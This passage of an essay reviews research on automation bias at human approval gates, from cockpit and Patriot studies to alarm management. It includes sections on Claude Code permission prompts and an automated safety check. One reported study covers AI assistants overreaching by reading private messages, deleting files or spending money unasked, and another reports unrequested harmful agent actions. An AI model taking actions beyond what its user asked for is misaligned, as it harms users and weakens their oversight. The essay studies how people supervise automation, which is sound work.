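Shutting down an engine may also have seemed the safer mistake to the pilots, since a real fire can destroy an aircraft and most airliners can fly with one engine out. But this explanation does not fit their questionnaire answers or account for why they remembered indicators that were absent.

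The experimenters also made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only by searching the data afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the experiment gives designers of approval gates some reason to doubt that naming an approver will make that person careful.

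Aviation Today mentions a separate study that compared crews using traditional paper checklists with crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Only 25 per cent of the paper group shut down an engine, against 75 per cent of the automated group. A paper checklist makes pilots read the instruments themselves, which may be why the paper group was slower to act.

### A second person and a prompt to verify

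An airline would say that its cockpits have two pilots so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka's second study tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and the rest in pairs. The task was the same, with four flights and again six unannounced events and six wrong directives. In each pair, one student worked the joystick and buttons. The other helped monitor the screen while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

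Psychologists had reasons to expect that people would do either better or worse in groups. People often work harder at familiar tasks when someone else is present, but they tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In one earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those watching alone.

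Adding a second person made no detectable difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. If two people had checked independently, and either could stop a wrong directive, a pair would have followed fewer than two. The two students' failures were evidently not independent. Both watched the same screen, received directives from the same aid, and had other work to do.

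In half the sessions, the experimenters added the word "Verify" to every directive. This had no effect either, nor did telling participants beforehand that they must verify. The only measure that helped was explaining the two kinds of error before the flights, and it reduced only commission errors. The prompt failed because it appeared on both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't help participants decide which to doubt, and it didn't make checking any easier.

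Unlike students doing sums, members of an airline crew train together and have a duty to challenge each other. Yet the errors persisted in a companion simulation that NASA ran with professional pilots. Because every crew had two members, the simulation could not show whether a second pilot reduces the problem, only that one does not eliminate it.

### Failing to look, and looking without effect

An operator can follow a wrong proposal because they never saw the contrary evidence, or because they saw it and gave it too little weight. Moving the relevant gauge next to the proposal might help in the first case but do nothing in the second.

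To separate the two, Skitka ran three further studies in which people could not miss the evidence. In one, 70 students imagined they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right, for example 50 per cent of the time for the computer and 80 per cent for the gauges.

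Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable and showed no preference between equally reliable ones. Stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages just as close to zero. Skitka concluded that the participants in her simulator had failed to look at the gauges, because a tendency to discount the gauges should also have appeared in the stories.

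That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The students read stories that stated the contradiction and the odds explicitly, and they had nothing else to do. Their answers show that people can weigh a gauge against a computer when they are given both. In the simulator, a participant might have glanced at a gauge without taking in what it meant.

The car and reactor stories also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the reactor story, students tended to follow the computer when only the computer indicated a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when only the gauges did (−0.38). The preference was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car story, it disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood. A proposal at an approval gate is usually a proposal to act, so this preference would often favour approval, whatever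 the operator thinks of the machine.

Flight planners showed a subtler effect. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy gave airline pilots one of three planning tools for rerouting a flight around bad weather. With the first, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use. The second could also find a route within limits the pilot set. The third proposed a route by itself as soon as it detected a problem. In one case, the computer's route was poor because the program did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast.

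Pilots who received that route automatically explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept it than those who had sketched their own, although both groups could see the same weather. Smith and his colleagues thought that an early recommendation could influence how pilots judged the situation. A pilot who first sees a sensible-looking route between two storms may judge the gap to be wider than a pilot who looks at the storms first would. If so, the pilot's approval is no longer an independent check, even if they study the route carefully.

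The clearest evidence that looking at the relevant data is not always enough to catch a wrong output comes from the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support plant, which controlled cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could test the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, such as a flow rate or tank level, and the computer logged each one they opened. After several correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

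Some participants accepted the aid's wrong output without opening all the readings they needed to check it, as Skitka's account would predict. Others opened every reading, including those that contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch concluded that some of these people had noticed the contradiction and discounted it, while others had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

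Mosier uses the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 into high ground near Strasbourg to show how a number can look right but mean something else. Investigators believed that the pilots had intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The pilots had entered the figure themselves rather than following advice, but they too could have read the display and seen what they expected.

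### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey brought these findings together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come largely from how people distribute their attention. A person doing several tasks at once has to decide, mostly without thinking, how often to check each one. They check reliable automation less often because the other tasks will suffer if neglected and the automated one apparently will not. When they do check it, they may process the information less thoroughly because they already expect a particular answer.

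At first, skipping checks saves effort and causes no visible harm, because the automation is usually right. Each success makes the operator less likely to check the next output. A failure can reverse this, but only if the operator notices it. An operator who approves a bad set point and never learns that it damaged a pump will see the approval as another success.

This account explains why constant reliability was worse than variable reliability in the 1993 experiment, and why nearly everyone caught the failures when there was only one task. It also explains how Skitka's students could doubt the aid and follow it anyway, since their stated opinion of its reliability could change without changing how often they looked at the gauges. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found more direct evidence in a 2005 experiment that tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers. When the aid failed to announce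 a conflict between aircraft, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than they did when working without the aid.

One of Skitka's results fits less well with the idea that people take attention away from an automated task to spend it on others. If they did, their performance on the other tasks should improve, but students with the aid were no better at tracking the target with the joystick than students without it, and they found the work just as hard. Perhaps more attention would not have improved their tracking, or perhaps people with an aid do less, as one would expect from social loafing.

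The 2010 review also found these errors in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them. This fits an explanation based on attention, since experienced operators have had more uneventful hours in which to learn that checking is unnecessary.

### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" are folk labels, familiar words that researchers use in place of an explanation. For example, an investigator finds that a crew missed an indication and writes that the crew was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed indication. No observation could show such a claim to be false, and the word can be applied to almost any accident. It also sounds like a moral failing, which may discourage the investigator from asking why the display was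 so easy to overlook.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove that the operator checked too seldom. Nobody can watch everything, so even an operator who monitors perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show that an operator checked too little, a researcher needs a standard for how often the operator should have checked.

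A rough standard is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong proposal, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In Skitka's first study, the probability *p* that a directive was wrong was 0.06, and the probability *d* that a glance at the gauges would reveal the error was close to 1, because the gauges were always right. A glance was therefore worthwhile if following a wrong directive was more than about 17 times as bad as the effort of looking. Skipping it may have been reasonable for a student with no stake in the result and a joystick to attend to, but it would certainly be a serious error for a pilot about to shut down an engine.

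Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that concepts of this kind rest on a large body of experiments, make predictions that can fail, and can be measured separately from the errors they are meant to explain. Researchers can measure complacency separately in Manzey's life-support plant because verifying each diagnosis requires a known set of readings, and they can count how many of these a participant opened. A participant who opens two of the four required readings is checking too little, even if the diagnosis is right.

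Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the term "complacency" still applies to accident reports, which rarely record what people looked at. Calling the Cali crew complacent would add nothing to the finding that they executed an entry without verifying it. The objection is much weaker against experiments that log what people looked at, but those experiments have also made the term less important, since "opened two of four readings" is more informative.

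### Experiments with AI advice

Most of the aids in these experiments were simple programs with planned failures. The closest modern parallel to the flight-planning study is *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), in which professional pilots chose where to divert a flight. Eight pilots used a baseline tool without AI, and three other groups of eight used different versions with AI. In the third scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred. The system did not consider air traffic, but pilots who did had reason to avoid Hanover.

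One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover, compared with six, four and three in the three AI groups. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance. In the first two scenarios, nearly all the pilots with AI agreed with it, but in the second, nearly all the pilots without AI also picked the same airport. Agreement with a system is evidence of its influence only if there is an unaided group for comparison.

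The timing of the advice may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets and members of the public decided in a series of scenarios whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so accepting a contradictory recommendation meant changing their minds. At an approval gate, the operator normally sees the machine's answer first, and agreeing with it takes the least effort.

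The effort of correcting an error matters even when operators have no second task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. Approval gates often make rejecting harder than accepting too, because an operator can accept a proposal with one key but has to devise another proposal to reject it.

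Such results may not apply to people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Percentages measured on students or online workers are therefore a poor guide to how often operators in a control room will err, but experts are still susceptible, since virtually all of Mosier's pilots shut down a healthy engine.

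There is less evidence on AI advice in control rooms. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2024) tested an AI system that guided people through problems in a simulated chemical plant. The system improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. But as they came to depend on the guidance, their awareness of the plant's state could decline, which would leave them with less information to judge the next recommendation. Skitka's result was similar in that the aid raised the overall score, but its users missed what it did not announce.

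Aircraft makers and air forces are now testing AI assistants in the cockpit. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots tried one from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in a simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, a European Union research summary. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it, and how it affects their workload and awareness. Stanford University (2026) describes another assistant, which runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists when a warning light comes on. Its developers tested it in a simulator and a Learjet, and were still analysing the results in January 2026.

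An assistant that finds the right page in seconds could be a real help in an emergency. But it would also replace the pilot's search through the manual with one quick answer, and during that search the pilot might have noticed that another page fitted the symptoms better. The experimenters cannot learn how often pilots miss a better page by asking them about trust and workload, since Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong directives despite having modest opinions of it. The experimenters would need to include some wrong answers and count how many the pilots accept.

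## What repeated prompts, rare errors and short deadlines do to approval

In Skitka's first experiment, about one directive in sixteen was wrong. Wrong proposals are much rarer at many approval gates in real use, and the operator may also answer similar prompts a hundred times a day or have only a minute to decide.

### When a check is worth making

By the condition given earlier, a check is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents, *p* × *d* × *L*, exceeds the effort it takes, *c*. Suppose a computer recommends settings to a plant operator, one setting in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong one leads to 20 hours of repairs. Checking a setting takes 30 seconds and catches four in five of the wrong ones. On average, each check then saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 20 hours, or about 58 seconds, of repair time, nearly twice the time it takes.

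Checking every setting saves time on average, but it won't look that way to the operator. Each check takes half a minute, and 999 out of 1,000 find nothing. An operator who skips 1,000 checks saves about eight hours and causes, on average, 16 hours of repairs that checking would have prevented. The operator notices the time saved on every skipped check, but the repairs come rarely and all at once. There is a 61 per cent chance that 500 settings in a row will all be sound, so most operators who accept that many unchecked will have seen no harm from it. Somebody else may also have to do the repairs, in which case the operator spends time on the checks and gets none of the benefit.

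Now suppose engineers improve the computer until only one setting in 10,000 is wrong. A check saves less than six seconds of repairs on average but still takes 30 seconds, so the operator is right to stop checking. Before the improvement, 10,000 settings included ten wrong ones, and a careful operator would have caught eight of them. Now they include one, and the operator lets it through. The computer makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that reach the plant has only halved, from two to one.

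### Rare errors and familiar warnings

People looking for errors miss a larger share of them when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who seldom found a tool gave up searching sooner.

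Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned this explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had got into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the key before they could stop themselves. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people searching baggage images still missed many rare targets when they could correct their answers.

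An approval gate could fail under either explanation. An operator who stops reading too soon misses the error, and one who notices it just after pressing "accept" may be unable to withdraw the approval. However, the percentages may not carry over, because pictures of tools are very different from route clearances.

People respond less strongly to something they meet repeatedly without consequence, an effect called habituation. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later exposures.

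In everyday use, people ignore some warnings more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked through 70 per cent of warnings about faulty security certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33 per cent of the equivalent warnings. Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, so its users saw fewer repeats, which may explain part of the difference. Users of both browsers clicked through less than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. Certificate warnings often come from harmless mistakes by a site's owner, so people may have learned which warnings were usually false.

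### How control rooms limit interruptions

Process engineers encountered this problem with alarms. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion in 1994. They could not have investigated each one, and the important alarms were hard to pick out.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, later published a guide to alarm systems that includes benchmarks for the average load on one operator when the plant is running steadily.

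| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

Engineers meet these targets mainly by removing alarms. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that requires no action from the operator belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. Engineers check each alarm against this definition, then give the highest priority to only a small share of those that remain.

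The same test would remove many approval prompts. A prompt whose only plausible answer is "yes" uses up attention that the operator may need for the next one. EEMUA's figures are practical benchmarks for alarms and were not derived from catch rates at approval gates, so they are best read as a rough guide to how few interruptions a person can handle properly while doing another job.

### One dangerous command among many

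Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes and runs programs on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these permission prompts. The company published the results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people approve too readily.

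Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At EEMUA's rate of one alarm every ten minutes, a control room operator would get 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift.

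The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped it. *L* in the checking condition was therefore close to zero, and developers protecting their own projects might well do better. Knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful, if anything. The stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so they cannot explain why the catch rate fell. Fatigue or habituation probably explains the fall, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

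The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Of the 116 it let through, the testers stopped only six. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, so the human approval would have added almost nothing. The testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, which suggests that both had trouble with the same commands. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands either would have blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocks too much can still have a high catch rate.

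In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people treat different prompts differently. The 97 per cent alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Plans also give users more to object to, such as solving the wrong problem or taking a roundabout route, whereas a single command may make little sense without the plan behind it. Still, the same people evidently can refuse the agent when a prompt concerns something they understand and care about.

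Many users have removed the approval gate for some or all commands. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to turn off approval even for the few commands that deserve a careful look.

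Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

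Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

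Some of this selectivity is sensible. In the survey, 77 per cent said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, where *L* is larger, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected, which suggests a larger *p*. Selective checking fails when a dangerous request looks routine. The answers are also self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who grew less careful is probably higher than the third who admitted it.

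### Actions that look helpful

A user with no software background may find a plain-language request easier to judge than a shell command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested plain-language approval requests with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

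Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. They approved some kinds of unrequested action far more often than others.

| Unrequested action | Participants who approved it, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
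| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Of the overreaching actions, participants approved the call to the airport most often, probably because it seemed helpful and nearly harmless. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent of the overreach. Approving it was arguably not an error, since a traveller may be glad of a call nobody requested, and a user who says yes has authorised it. About a third of the participants also allowed the reading of private messages, which is harder to defend.

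These participants blocked a much larger share of bad proposals than Anthropic's testers did. They answered far fewer prompts, the prompts were written in ordinary words, and more than a third of them concerned overreach. The low-prevalence effect would predict a better catch rate under those conditions, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap it explains.

Another 44 participants answered only ten prompts, because an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions. All seven cases of overreach were among the remaining ten. This group had more time per prompt, about 12 seconds, but blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, slightly less than the people who had answered all 18. They should have done better if rarity and repetition were the main problem. Removing routine prompts didn't make people more willing to refuse in a short session, though it may help over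 a working day.

The other 35 participants began by setting standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and then approved 67 per cent of the overreach it asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 per cent of all overreach.

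Yan's experiment cannot explain why this group approved so much, but it does show that people can approve actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would want an assistant to take various actions. The rule-setting group later received 56 prompts for overreaching actions that the participant had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them.

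All three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them, even though they blocked only 40 to 60 per cent of the overreach. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey also gave control as their main reason for preferring consent. Being asked for approval evidently makes people feel in control whether or not they block much. However, the three groups had no real money or messages at stake, and might have refused more if they had.

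### One minute to decide

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members.

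The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

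A deadline adds a cost to checking, because the missile may be real. If *D* is the expected loss from waiting when the proposal is right, a check is worthwhile only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

For the Patriot crew, *D* included their own deaths. The chance *d* that a check would reveal the error was also low, because the battery had little evidence from outside the proposal. The Tornado's identification transponder, which answers a radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, had a fault. The battery lacked the codes for another identification signal that coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. Waiting might have helped the crew more than looking more closely, but their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust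 the system.

The crew also had reason to greatly underestimate *p*. In an Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley counted eleven Patriot engagements by US units in the war, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the decisions to fire were wrong. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the operators' training relied on rote drills and did not include this information.

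Figures from the US Defense Science Board (2005) help explain how a system that was usually right could be wrong so often when it fired. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system mistook just one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. An operator who judged the system by how rarely it misclassified aircraft would be far too confident in its proposals to fire.

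Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Teaching crews to rely on their own judgement would not have removed the danger, because people under pressure can misread a correct display as well as accept a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with AEGIS, a similar US Navy system whose crews learned to put human decisions first. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

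After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give themselves more time by keeping Patriot's launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". Hawley describes how this improvised gate failed when radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

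The officer had consented without realising it, much like the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment who approved a change without knowing everything the automation would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He later used a general's description of the job, "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", to sum up the problem.

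The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. An outside authority could see more of the airspace than an isolated crew, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission. Hawley thought the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

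## When an explanation helps an operator catch a wrong recommendation

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and very little evidence besides the symbol on their display. Designers can give operators more information by attaching an explanation to the proposal. It may be a list of the factors that most influenced the computer's calculation, a stated reason, a confidence score, or a view of the equipment or airspace involved. Designers write some of these explanations in advance, and standard algorithms produce others. An explanation can help an operator catch a wrong proposal, but it can also make the operator more likely to accept one.

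### One valve, two explanations

Suppose a computer in a chemical plant recommends closing the valve that feeds a vessel because a sensor shows the vessel's pressure rising towards its limit. But the sensor has failed. The pressure is normal, and closing the valve would stop production for a day.

On one version of the screen, the proposal appears beside live readings from that sensor and from two other gauges on the same vessel. The operator sees one reading climbing while the other two hold steady, and within a few seconds has good reason to suspect the sensor. On another version, the proposal comes with the sentence "Closing this valve keeps the vessel within its safe pressure range." This is true of the valve in general, whether or not the sensor is working. The operator still has to open another page to see the gauges, but may feel less need to after reading the explanation.

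In the checking condition, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the live readings reduce *c*, the effort a check takes, and increase *d*, the chance that it reveals the error. The sentence changes neither, and lowers only the operator's estimate of *p*, the chance that the proposal is wrong, while the true chance stays the same. The readings are a checkable explanation because they let the operator test the proposal against evidence with less effort than working it out afresh. A persuasive justification, such as the sentence, makes a proposal more convincing whether or not the proposal becomes easier to check.

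Quick checks matter most when errors are rare. In the earlier example of a computer that gets one setting in 10,000 wrong, a 30-second check saved less than six seconds of repair time on average. If showing the readings beside the proposal cuts the check to three seconds, checking becomes worthwhile again.

The same explanation can help an operator catch a wrong recommendation or make them more likely to accept it. A panel of live readings looks authoritative, and an operator may find it reassuring without reading it. If every reading comes from a failed sensor, the panel may reassure the operator but won't help them catch the error.

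### Agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in early experiments that seemed to show people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. The AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores. In one experiment, people who tried to spot fake reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

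Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and those who passed a screening test judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote their own arguments for the wrong ones.

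On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89 per cent for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and was 88 per cent for those who also saw the highlighted words. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

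The participants had more reason to look for errors than many operators do. They learned after each answer whether it was right, and on the reviews they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's score. Yet only 17 of 409 participants mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning when they described how they had worked. Another 29 used it to skim the review faster, so they read less of the evidence that could have shown the AI was wrong.

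Participants were poor judges of what helped them. On the beer reviews, those who saw explanations chosen by an expert were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them rated the AI's assistance useful (70 per cent compared with 57 per cent).

The AI got eight reviews wrong in each set of 50, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was less confident. A participant could have come across nearly all the errors by carefully reading only those 25. *p* was 28 per cent in the low-confidence half and 4 per cent in the other, so the confidence figure, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, gave people a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others.

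But the researchers first had to correct the AI's confidence scores, which were a poor match for its accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that reliable confidence scores are harder to get from language models than from older predictive systems. Even well-corrected scores don't warn the operator of errors the system makes with high confidence. For example, the computer at the valve could report 99 per cent confidence after its sensor failed if it had no way to detect the failure.

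### When checking is cheap

Bansal's participants could judge a review in about 17 seconds, so an explanation could save them little effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations had failed in so many experiments because they saved too little effort. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and will check more if an explanation saves them enough work.

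In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, it also showed the path to that exit. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong exits |
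|---|---|
| Highlighted the path in a small or medium maze | No detectable change |
| Highlighted the path in a large maze | Fell |
| Described the path in words ("left, up, right") | No detectable change |
| Highlighted the path in a large maze, in blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent, in a large maze | Fell |

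Highlighting the path saved participants much more effort in a large maze of 50 squares by 50 than in a small one, where they could find the exit almost as easily as they could check the path. A written path contained the same information, but readers had to match each word to a square, and it did no better than a recommendation with no explanation. The designers of a control room display could make the same mistake by listing the right readings in a paragraph instead of showing them on the plant diagram.

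The result of zero with blue highlighting is less impressive than it looks, because a program that can mark where its own path breaks the rules could withhold the recommendation instead. That condition shows that people refuse a proposal when the screen points out its error, which is much easier than finding the error themselves. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, since every wrong answer broke a rule that participants could see on the screen, whereas a wrong set point in a refinery may break no visible rule.

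### An explanation as a means of verification

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, drew a general argument from these findings in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but is quick to check.

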